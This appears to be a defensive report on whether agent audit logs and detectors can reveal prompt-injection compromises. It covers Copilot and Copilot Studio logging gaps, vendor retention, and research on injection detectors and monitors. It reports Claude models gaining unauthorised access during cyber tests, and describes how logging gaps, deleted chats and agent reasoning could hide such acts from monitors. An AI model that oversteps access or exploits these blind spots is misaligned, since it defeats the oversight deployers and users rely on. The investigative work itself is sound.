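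Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrators' actions for at least a year, security events for 90 days, and background information for 30 days. It also suggests adjusting these periods to an organisation's mean time to detect an intrusion, so that the organisation can save money by keeping some logs for less time. This adjustment is risky because an organisation that has found only its short intrusions will have a low mean. If it shortens its retention periods to match, it becomes even less likely to find a long intrusion.

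Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases. More spies may have broken in, or investigators may have become better at finding those already there. Either would raise the median, even though better detection would be good news.

### What carries over to agents

None of these figures measures how often agents are compromised. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. That judgement is based on intrusions that victims found and investigated, so it can't account for unnoticed attacks on agents. Companies also used agents much less in 2025 than they do now.

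Breach statistics may also list an incident that involved an agent under another category. Mandiant investigated a case in which attackers had tampered with a software package so that it installed QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and access tokens. QUIETVAULT checked the victim's computer for AI command-line tools and, if it found any, gave them a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. The program then tried to collect access tokens and copy them to a public page on the code-hosting site GitHub. Mandiant correctly describes this as a supply-chain compromise, but it was also a compromise of an agent.

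The findings on lost evidence seem likely to apply to autonomous agents too, because they depend more on how organisations keep records than on how attackers get in. UNC6201 was hard to spot because it used real passwords and its actions resembled an administrator's. A hijacked mail assistant is hard to spot for a similar reason, because it already acts with an employee's permissions.

Dwell time transfers less well to agents. It measures how long an attacker is present, but a prompt injection may do all its harm in a single run that lasts a few minutes. For the deployer, the important interval is between that run and the search. It could be long, because no later activity might reveal the attack. If a figure from ordinary breaches had to be used, the 122 days for espionage would be a better guess than the overall 14 days, at least for quiet theft. Even 122 days may be too low, since spies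 who stay in a network for months have many chances to make a mistake that exposes them.

Deployers may also get fewer warnings from outside. A thief who wants a company's pricing plan has no reason to reveal the theft by sending a ransom note. Security firms often recognise an intrusion because they have seen the same malware or servers elsewhere, but an instruction hidden in an email may involve neither. The vendor is better placed than most outsiders to notice a pattern because it can see runs from many customers. How well this works depends on what the vendor records and shares, as Microsoft's customers learned in a 2023 breach.

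### Storm-0558: a break-in that most victims could not see

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email held in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) linked the group to China and counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

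The intruders had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens for consumer accounts, so they could forge tokens and didn't need anyone's password. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's systems, Exchange Online also accepted the forged tokens for business and government accounts. The mail service treated them as genuine, so there was no run of failed logins to attract attention.

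The State Department noticed the activity in mid-June because it had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of individual mail items being opened, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual entries. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft. Customers with cheaper licences didn't get this log and had to wait for Microsoft to tell them about the compromise. Until then, they could have searched every record available to them, found nothing, and truthfully reported no evidence of a compromise.

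Microsoft could identify the key, but not how or when the intruders had stolen it. In September 2023, it published a probable explanation in which a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a file of diagnostic data, staff had moved the file to a less protected network, and the intruders had reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that, because of its retention policies, it no longer had logs that could show the theft. In March 2024, it added a correction saying that it had not found any crash file that contained the key. The Board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how the theft had happened, and criticised it for taking months to correct its public account.

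In July 2023, after the breach and discussions with CISA, Microsoft announced that it would give customers with standard licences more detailed logs, including records of access to email, at no extra charge. It also doubled the default retention for those customers from 90 to 180 days, which is long enough to cover the six weeks in which the intruders are known to have read mail. If the intruders stole the key in 2021, however, any record of the theft would have been deleted under a 180-day limit long before anyone at the State Department saw an alert.

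## What agent products record and what they leave out

Most of Storm-0558's victims could not see the break-in because their licences didn't include the log that recorded it. Two years later, Zack Korman found a gap in Microsoft's audit log, which customers did have. Korman is chief technology officer of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring. On 4 July 2025, he was creating log entries to test a feature Pistachio was building when he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without the log showing it.

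### Copilot's missing file names

When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log should record the interaction and list the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when Korman asked for a summary but told Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot summarised it and the record listed no file. This worked on any file, including those Copilot had not read before.

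Korman first ran into the problem by accident, so he concluded that any organisation using Copilot probably had an incomplete log. This is plausible, but nobody has published how often the problem occurred. Korman couldn't show an accidental case because Copilot had cut the chat from his history.

Deliberate exploitation of this gap is the more serious problem. An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise one confidential file after another, and the log would not have listed any of them, however complete it was for other users. An instruction hidden in an email could presumably have made Copilot do the same.

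Microsoft had apparently received a warning. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed the behaviour a year earlier. heise's *AI assistant* dates the disclosure to a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If so, the gap was open for at least a year, including all five months that Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak, and a customer who searched Copilot's audit log for signs of EchoLeak was searching a log with this gap. Microsoft may have had internal records that its customers did not have.

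### Why Microsoft did not tell its customers

Korman reported the flaw on the day he found it. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although according to Microsoft's case tracker, staff were still trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.

Korman then asked when the flaw would get a CVE number, which identifies it in the main public catalogue of software flaws. By his account, Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that it would install this fix itself. Korman pointed out that this contradicted the company's own policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. Microsoft answered that it had rated this flaw "important",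 one level below "critical". On a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers.

Korman concedes that the decision followed Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. The CVE programme's rules encourage companies to publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act on it or assess the risk. Microsoft's argument holds only for the period after the fix, which protected customers without any effort on their part. A hospital that relies on the audit log to show who opened patient records still needed to assess the risk from before the fix, and it couldn't do so without knowing about the gap.

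### What the old logs can still support

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test run after the fix. The tester asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and this time the audit record listed the files Copilot had read.

The fix did not add the missing file names to older records, so a company can't use Copilot's audit log to show that nobody read a particular file through Copilot before 18 August 2025. If an older record lists no file, the user may have hidden one, a file may have been left out by accident, or the user may have asked an ordinary question that needed no file.

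The file service's log doesn't supply the missing information either. As Korman explains, when Copilot opens a file for a user, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access by that user. He considers this correct because the user didn't open the file directly. But it means investigators can't compare two separate records of the same read.

The faulty records still contained the user and the time, so a company could instead find the interactions with no files listed and look up the text of each one. If Copilot's reply summarises a confidential plan, someone read the plan. This works only for chats whose text has survived, and a careful thief would delete the chat.

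According to *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot logging for financial firms, Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, even for customers whose premium plan keeps file and mail records for a year. Under that default, the last of the faulty records expired in February 2026, so most companies can no longer examine them.

### Copilot Studio's missing events

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Microsoft documents which administrative changes the audit log records, and promises that this logging is on by default for every customer. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how Datadog tested that promise. Datadog sells log monitoring, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the logging.

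The test was simple. In August 2025 Datadog's researchers created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They then searched the audit log. After 30 minutes it contained only two kinds of event related to Copilot Studio, and after 24 hours nothing more had appeared. Four documented kinds were missing:

- a change to the agent's authentication, which controls whether users must sign in
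- a change to its connection to App Insights, a monitoring service that can log its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of it

Together, these gaps could have hidden an entire theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off the conversation log and published the changed agent. They could then have questioned it from outside the company as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft's ordinary record of a Copilot interaction requires a signed-in user, so the conversation would not have appeared there either. A security team could have searched all its records without finding the changes or the questions.

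Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and corrected the logging by 5 October. Datadog confirmed in mid-October that all four events were appearing. By 13 November two of them, the changes to authentication and to App Insights, had become unreliable again. These are the most useful of the four for an attacker to hide. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in January one event was appearing only sometimes and the other was still missing. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Both events were still unreliable when Datadog published its findings on 10 March.

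Both companies may be reporting their results accurately, since an intermittent fault can show up for one customer and not another. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence. If a log loses entries at random, one logged action rules out only loss rates above 95%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. A deployer would have to make about 60 test changes and find all of them in the log to show with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 5%. It would also have to repeat the test periodically, because Datadog's second failure came less than a month after its successful check.

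Fixing the logging can't recover the events that Copilot Studio never logged, and Datadog doesn't know how long the gap had existed before August 2025. Knowles suggests searching other records from that period, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio and the creation or deletion of agents. These can show who was using the tool, but not whether they removed an agent's sign-in requirement.

### What the vendors' documentation promises

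In both tests, the results differed from what Microsoft had documented, so documentation is best read as an upper limit on what a log contains. The table compares four products using their vendors' documentation. "Not public" means that only logged-in customers can see the details.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Cowork and Claude Code, Enterprise plan | A company's own agent on the Claude API |
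|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Text in the user's mailbox, not in the audit log | Yes | Yes, without the model's reasoning | No |
| Retrieved content | Names of files and messages, not their text | Not public | Text only | No |
| Tool calls with arguments | Names of plugins, no arguments | Not public | Yes, shortened if long | No |
| Tool results | No | Not public | Text only, shortened if long | No |
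| Configuration changes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate activity feed | Yes, in the activity feed |
| On by default | Yes, where the organisation has auditing on | Available to all Enterprise customers, who must download the logs | No | No |
| Kept for | 180 days for the audit log | 30 days | 6 years for sessions on users' machines, unless the customer sets another period | 6 years for the activity feed |
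| Who can delete | Users can delete chats, but a retention policy or legal hold preserves the text | Log entries are unchangeable and expire | Sessions on users' machines stay until they expire, and owners can shorten that period; deleting a chat also deletes any cloud session that Claude started from it | Not stated |

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, and Claude Code is its agent for programming. The last column is for companies that build their own agent and pay Anthropic only for use of the model. Anthropic says its log for these customers doesn't cover interactions with the model, so they have to record their agent's prompts and tool calls themselves.

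### Records about the conversation, and the conversation itself

According to Microsoft's list of fields, an audit record for Copilot identifies the user, the time, the application, and the files, emails or other items that Copilot opened. It includes an identification number for each prompt and reply, but not the text. The record also names any plugins and has a field for whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in an item that Copilot read. A positive value is a useful lead, but a negative one could mean either that there was no injection or that the detector missed it.

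Microsoft (2026) calls this design "metadata-first" in its announcement of a guide for investigators. Investigators following the guide first establish who used Copilot and when, then check what Copilot opened, and then weigh any alerts. TechInformed quotes the guide's statement that audit logs "do not store full prompt and response text", and reports that investigators need other Microsoft tools to retrieve that text. The guide's full workflow also requires licences for several security products. Microsoft writes elsewhere in its documentation that the audit log captures prompts and responses from Copilot Studio agents, but the list of fields supports the guide's statement that the full text is not stored.

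Suppose the mail assistant from the earlier example had been Copilot. The audit record would list the outsider's message and the pricing plan, but not the employee's request for a summary of the morning's mail. An investigator would need to retrieve the prompt to notice that the task didn't seem to require the pricing plan. The white text would be in the original email, and the address that received the summary would be in the mail system's records.

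Microsoft keeps the text of prompts and replies in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. If the user deletes the chat, the company's retention policy determines how long the text stays searchable. If the policy is to keep messages for 30 days and the user deletes one on day 10, staff can still find it until at least day 30. If the policy only deletes messages and never preserves them, the text can disappear within days. An intruder using the user's account might be able to delete the chat too.

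Anthropic's transcripts contain much more of what an investigator needs, including the text of tool calls and their results. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcripts leave out images, PDFs, web search results, tool definitions and the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent). A short note marks where most of the omitted content was.

Some of these omissions matter a great deal for prompt injection, because PDFs and web pages are obvious places to hide an instruction. If the mail assistant's invoice had been a PDF with white text in it, the transcript would show the assistant opening the pricing plan and sending the summary, but not the text that caused it to do so. The investigator would know that something was wrong but would have to find the original file to learn why. If the instruction came from a web page that has since changed,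 the original may no longer exist.

The system can also leave out an instruction near the end of a long document, because by default it truncates each tool input and each piece of text in a result at 10,000 bytes, or very roughly 1,600 English words. Investigators who know to ask can get up to about a megabyte, so the missing text is often available to them.

OpenAI's customers can download logs of conversations, administrators' actions, sign-ins and activity in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI added all but the conversation logs in December 2025. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, documentation for a tool that copies these logs, also lists categories for apps and custom agents. OpenAI's detailed documentation is open only to logged-in Enterprise and education customers. So when a company says it searched its ChatGPT logs, an outsider can't easily tell whether those logs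 would have shown an agent's tool calls and their arguments.

### When recording starts and ends

OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. If a flaw had been open for five months before the vendor fixed it, a company searching its records on the day of the fix could check only the last 30 days, unless it had been downloading the logs from the start.

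Anthropic's six-year period begins only when the customer's most senior administrator, the Primary Owner, turns on the Compliance API, which provides the transcripts. Sessions that ended earlier don't appear. For some products, recording wasn't possible at all until recently. MintMCP, which sells a competing way to log agents, reports that Anthropic used to exclude Cowork from its audit logs, Compliance API and data exports, and quotes Anthropic's advice not to use Cowork for regulated work. MintMCP has a commercial reason to stress the gap, but Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* also says that the new transcripts close "a gap".

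Anthropic counts the retention period separately for each exchange with the model, so the earliest exchanges in a long session expire first. It lists the oldest surviving exchange as the session's start, so once early exchanges expire, the session appears to have started later than it did. An investigator could miss the poisoned message that began an attack and be unable to tell from the start date that there were earlier exchanges.

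An empty result can also be ambiguous. When an investigator requests a particular session, "not found" can mean that the session never existed, that it expired, that it belongs to an organisation the investigator's key doesn't cover, or that a zero-retention contract prevented Anthropic from saving it. A company that reports finding no such session should therefore say which of the last three explanations it has ruled out.

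Customers who copy transcripts into their own archive can miss sessions without noticing. New exchanges take a few minutes to become searchable, so software that requests only the sessions updated since its last request can permanently skip one that was still being processed. Anthropic recommends overlapping the time ranges of the requests by a few minutes and occasionally rechecking an older period.

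An owner can also hide existing transcripts by shortening the retention period, because Anthropic's system immediately stops returning any that are older than the new limit. An intruder who took over an owner's account could use this setting to hide evidence, although the change itself may appear in the activity feed, whose entries are kept for six years (Anthropic's *API and data retention*).

### Agents on a user's own machine

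Claude Code and the desktop version of Cowork can open files and run commands directly on an employee's computer. Anthropic builds transcripts of these sessions from the requests that reach its servers, so nobody has to install anything on the computer, and an intruder there can't alter what Anthropic has already saved. But the transcripts show what the user asked and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device", as Anthropic puts it.

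Suppose an agent runs a script that collects 200 files and uploads them to an outside server. The transcript would contain the command and the script's output, which might be only the word "done". The files wouldn't appear because they never passed through the model. To learn what left the computer, investigators would need records from its security software or the company's network logs. Mandiant found that security software often keeps detailed activity records for only 7 to 30 days, so the transcript could still exist years after the evidence needed to interpret it is gone.

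The same agent can also run without leaving a transcript in the company's account. Anthropic's service doesn't return Claude Code sessions that use a developer's API key or reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. An employee might use these routes for convenience, or an intruder might use them to avoid the record. To claim that its transcripts cover every session, a company would have to show that nobody used them.

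Companies can collect a second set of records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to a system that the customer runs. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters an address for the logs. Each event it then sends has a label linking it to the prompt that triggered it, which an investigator needs to compare an employee's request with the agent's actions.

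By default, however, current versions leave out the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls. When an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, the log includes the names of the tool and its server only if it also includes the arguments. The mail assistant's log might show that a tool ran successfully after the employee's request, but not that the tool sent mail or to whom.

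Administrators can turn on the fuller record, but only on each device separately, and the setting doesn't apply to sessions that staff start on the web or in the mobile app. Some older versions of the desktop app sent the full text of prompts by default, but stop doing so after an update. A company that never changed a setting could therefore have logs that include full prompts only up to the date of the update.

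Events can also fail to reach the customer's log without warning. When a session runs on a user's computer, Anthropic's software sends the events from that computer over its own network connection, so an intruder who controls the computer could presumably block them. For cloud sessions, the customer's log address has to meet several technical requirements. If it doesn't, the administrator can still save the settings, but those sessions send no events. In either case, comparing the log with Anthropic's transcripts could reveal missing sessions, provided the customer keeps both.

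### Zero-retention contracts

Under its zero-retention contracts, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after returning the reply. Sessions run on users' machines under such a contract don't appear in the Compliance API.

Anthropic makes an exception for conversations that its automated safety systems flag, which it may keep for up to two years. These are a poor basis for a later search because they include only what the systems already flagged as suspicious.

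Anthropic's zero-retention contracts exclude several features that agents commonly use. When an agent runs code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep data from that environment for up to 30 days. Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic normally hosts, keep their transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise. The vendor may therefore hold some recent records even for a customer with a zero-retention contract, depending on which models and features the customer's agents used.

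A deployer can also keep its own copies. When an agent operates a computer through screenshots, for instance, the screenshots stay in the customer's systems, and a company that builds its own agent can save every prompt and tool call before sending it to the model. A zero-retention contract then limits only what the vendor can search. If the deployer kept nothing, the vendor's finding of no sign of compromise in that customer's sessions would be close to worthless, because the vendor would have no record of an attack that its systems failed to flag.

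## Experiments in finding a compromise from an agent's saved records

Even complete records are useful only if a reviewer recognises the evidence of a compromise in them. Recognition is one of the three factors in the sensitivity of a search, and the earlier worked example used an assumed value of one half for it. Researchers have begun to measure recognition by giving people or AI models saved records of agent runs and asking them to find the run, step or document where something went wrong.

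### Spotting attacked runs in a log

A deployer searching its old logs usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector for this situation, a small neural network that processes a saved run step by step, including the agent's stated reasoning, and checks whether each action involves an address outside the user's known contacts. It then classifies the whole run as compromised or not, and labels the step where a malicious instruction came in and the steps that served the attacker.

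In a test on 1,722 simulated runs, DriftNet missed 12 of the 775 (1.5%) in which an agent had obeyed an injected instruction. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had read such an instruction and ignored it. A cruder detector, which counted suspicious keywords and outside addresses, missed 42% of the attacks. It missed 89% of those in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then went back to the user's task, as the mail assistant did when it sent out the pricing plan and then produced the digest as usual. DriftNet missed 1.4% of these attacks, but 7% of those in which the agent acted on the instruction several steps after reading it.

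Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12 missed runs. In nine of them, the step that supposedly introduced the attack contained no legible instruction. They attributed this largely to flaws in the simulated data. Real logs can have the same gap for other reasons. For instance, Anthropic's transcripts leave out the contents of PDFs.

The detector also flagged 8 of 525 ordinary runs. This false-alarm rate of 1.5% would produce about 15,200 alerts per million ordinary runs. Because 525 is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 3%, or roughly 7,000 to 30,000 alerts. Suppose that ten runs in a million are compromised and the detector catches them all. Only about one alert in 1,500 would then be real. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 32 working weeks to go through them, and would probably dismiss some of the real ones along the way. Raising the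 detector's threshold would help little, since it assigned 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability of attack above 99%. (The other six false alarms were harmless runs that the researchers had designed to look suspicious.)

These figures may also overstate the detector's accuracy. A single language model generated all the runs, and none is longer than 11 steps. Each run is set in a fictional organisation, and some organisations appear mostly in attacked runs. A program that used only the organisation's name would classify 87% of the test runs correctly, so the detector may have learned some names as well as signs of attack. That can't explain how well it located individual steps, but it makes its results on whole runs less impressive.

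Many deployers use a simpler detector that inspects each text a tool returns. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these. At their default settings, the detectors flagged from 0% to 93% of harmless tool outputs. One of them, PIGuard, gave its highest suspicion score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

Liu then adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless outputs, to make their detection rates comparable. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. It caught 2% in AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The detector that did best in AgentDojo caught 82% of the attacks there and every attack in a simulated customer-service environment.

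The likely explanation is PIGuard's training data, which included more than 1,100 BIPIA examples. The data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in the customer-service records, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 56% of the others. A published detection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how well the detector would work on a deployer's own logs. Liu recommends testing detectors on the agent's own tool outputs.

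### Tracing a harmful action back to its source

Investigators have an easier job when they already know of one harmful action. In an example from *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Instructions hidden on the download page tell the agent to register the attacker's access key and, later, to clear its own memory. An auditor who notices only that the memory is gone needs to trace the attack back to the key, because the attacker can use the repository until somebody revokes the key.

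The tool works out which actions the user's request allowed, including unstated steps such as locating a file before sending it. It then marks the tool calls that were not allowed and traces them back from the known harmful action. If they lead back to a web page, email or other outside source, the tool reports a prompt injection and names the source.

The researchers hid 600 attacks, one at a time, among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer recognised 97% of the attacks as prompt injections and, for 94%, found the exact log entry where the injected instruction came in. The researchers also gave 100 of the attacks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to investigate directly. Codex recognised 93 as injections but found the right entry for only 70. It identified less than half of the attackers' tool calls, and about half of the calls it attributed to attackers were legitimate. A deployer that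 relied on a general-purpose agent would often learn that an attack had happened but might fail to remove an access key the attacker had added.

Every test behind the 97% began with an action already known to be harmful, so the figure doesn't measure what share of compromises a search would find without that starting point. AgentTracer also needs a record of the agent's reasoning to connect one tool call to the next. The transcripts Anthropic offers Enterprise customers omit the reasoning, so the tool couldn't work on them as designed.

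A log can also show what kind of source an attack came from without showing the specific source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research reports. The log was enough to rule out a model error and tampered web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the user's collection. But the log didn't record the function calls that loaded documents from that collection, and the analyst still had 1,518 places in the program's code to consider after using the log to narrow the search.

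Cai and colleagues' tool narrowed this to a single, correct place in each of eight test incidents. But if the program never logged what it loaded there, the analyst still doesn't know which document to delete, and can only tell the developers what to log in future. The tool also covers only programs that follow a fixed sequence of steps, not agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next.

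### Finding the step that went wrong

Most work on reading agent logs concerns ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. For each run, three experts marked the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The task was hard for the experts, who spent about 84 hours on it, or nearly half an hour per run, and were each unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

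Language models did much worse. The best method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. The scores can differ widely because a system may have only four or five agents but many steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given each log from one hand-built system all at once, often named the right agent for the wrong reason. It named the right agent in 60% of runs but the right step in only 7%.

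Newer methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, and traces errors through the map. On Who&When, this found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. The same 2026 model found the right step in only 17.9% of cases when it read the whole log without the map, so most of the improvement came from the method rather than the model.

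Scores are higher on the successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful ones and keeping those that then failed. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of cases, compared with 69.7% from reading the log alone. Inserted errors are presumably easier to spot than natural ones. The correct answers are also more certain because the creators know where they inserted the error, whereas some answers marked wrong on the older benchmark may reflect mistakes by the experts.

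All of these experiments start with a run that visibly failed. But a compromised run may still complete the user's task, as the mail assistant's did, and then nobody has a reason to examine it.

### Why a correct answer may not be evidence

An AI investigator can also give a correct answer that the records don't support. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. The agents used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some runs, the researchers had added a malicious instruction to a document or a transaction description. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain what it was doing and list by label (such as "in-3") the inputs it was relying on.

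The researchers chose 64 runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. In each, they picked one value that the agent had used, such as the account number for a transfer. They then gave the records to two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked three questions:

- Did the value appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier outside records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite as its source?

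To answer the third question, a reader often needs a table showing which record each label refers to. The researchers supplied this table in some tests and withheld it in others. Without it, the right answer in 28 of the 64 cases was that the evidence was insufficient. The results for those 28 cases follow.

| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported findings | Justified abstentions | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported assertions that were correct |
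|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

(Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong in other ways.)

Sonnet guessed well without the table. In one run, the agent had read a bill, paid the account named on it, and cited "in-3". Sonnet correctly named the bill as the cited source both with and without the table, but only the table showed that "in-3" was the bill.

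Suppose the mail assistant's saved explanation reads "sending the summary as requested in input 3", and the table of labels is gone. The inbox contained both the outsider's message with the white text and a manager's message asking for the same summary to go to the same address. An AI reader correctly identifies input 3 as the outsider's message. But if input 3 had been the manager's message, the surviving records would have been identical, and the reader would presumably have given the same answer. The deployer therefore cannot use the answer to determine whether this was an attack or a task that a manager had requested.

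Asking a second model is a weak safeguard. In 11 of the 64 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so their agreement reflected a shared guess. The agent's own explanation didn't appear to help the models either. In a separate test of the second question, Luna found every record containing the value in 60 cases with only the tool log, and in 55 with the explanation as well. Sonnet did so in 64 and 63 cases, respectively. These differences are too small to show that explanations do harm.

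A simple program that matched text and looked up labels answered the third question correctly in all 64 cases, including the 28 in which it had to abstain. Each model gave 15 wrong answers to the same question, even with the table. Investigators would do better to use ordinary code for questions that code can answer, and to require any AI reader to cite the record behind each finding.

Yun and colleagues removed the table themselves, so their results don't show how often real products lose such links. They also tested only 13 different banking tasks and no human investigators. Even a supported finding shows only which source the agent cited, not why the agent acted.

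### Monitors that believe the agent

In September 2026, Anthropic tested its monitors on records of real incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reports that its recently built live monitors, which block an agent's attempts to escape its test environment, caught the behaviour reliably, but it gives no rate. Its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity would also have stopped all three incidents it replayed. However, it doesn't use those classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much legitimate work.

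Two other monitors, Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor, had mixed results. Auto mode checks each action before the agent carries it out. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, and is the closest of these tools to a search of saved records.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
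|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught; it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the offline monitor to classify the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

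Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a general solution, because the monitor would then probably have missed the internal research model's incident. That model eventually acknowledged the harm it had caused, and the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls and results themselves. A deployer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate anything either pass flags. Based on these figures, that would have caught all three incidents, although it would produce more false alarms.

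### What laboratory tests cannot show

Most of these experiments gave the reader a complete log, so they measured only whether the reader could recognize a compromise in it. Even a detector that did as well on real logs as DriftNet did in its test couldn't find evidence in records that were never made or have expired.

Researchers can also test only attacks they have thought of or already discovered. PIGuard's drop from 95% to 2% shows how much a detection rate can depend on whether the test resembles the training data, even when the attacks in both are publicly known. Anthropic replayed incidents it had already found, so its test can't show how its monitors would handle an incident it hasn't found.

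Finally, nobody in these tests was trying to evade the detector. A real attacker can download many of these detectors and reword an instruction until they no longer flag it, which is why Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper limits. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor without any attacker planning it, but an attacker who knew that a deployer's monitor read the agent's reasoning could try to produce the same effect on purpose. For example, the white text in the invoice email could add that the recipient is an approved partner who is expecting the pricing plan, and the assistant might then record that as its reason for sending the plan.

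## What vendors said after flaws in their agents were disclosed

The researchers who tested readers of saved records published their methods and error rates. By contrast, a vendor that discloses a flaw in its agent usually says in a sentence or two whether anyone exploited it, without explaining how it knows. To judge that claim, a customer needs to know how long the flaw was open, which records would show an attack, and whether anyone searched them.

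### EchoLeak

Microsoft claimed that it had dealt with EchoLeak "before our customers were impacted." SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft also published a security advisory on the same day as Aim Security's findings. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in the advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw against real targets.

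The claim became stronger as journalists repeated it. Windows Central stated in the headline of *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* that "there was no data breach". Readers could reasonably have taken this as the result of an investigation, but Microsoft's spokesperson had not mentioned one.

The period the claim covers is also unclear. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and discovered further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. The flaw presumably existed for some time before Aim found it. A search based on Aim's original attack might also have missed attacks that used the problems Microsoft discovered later.

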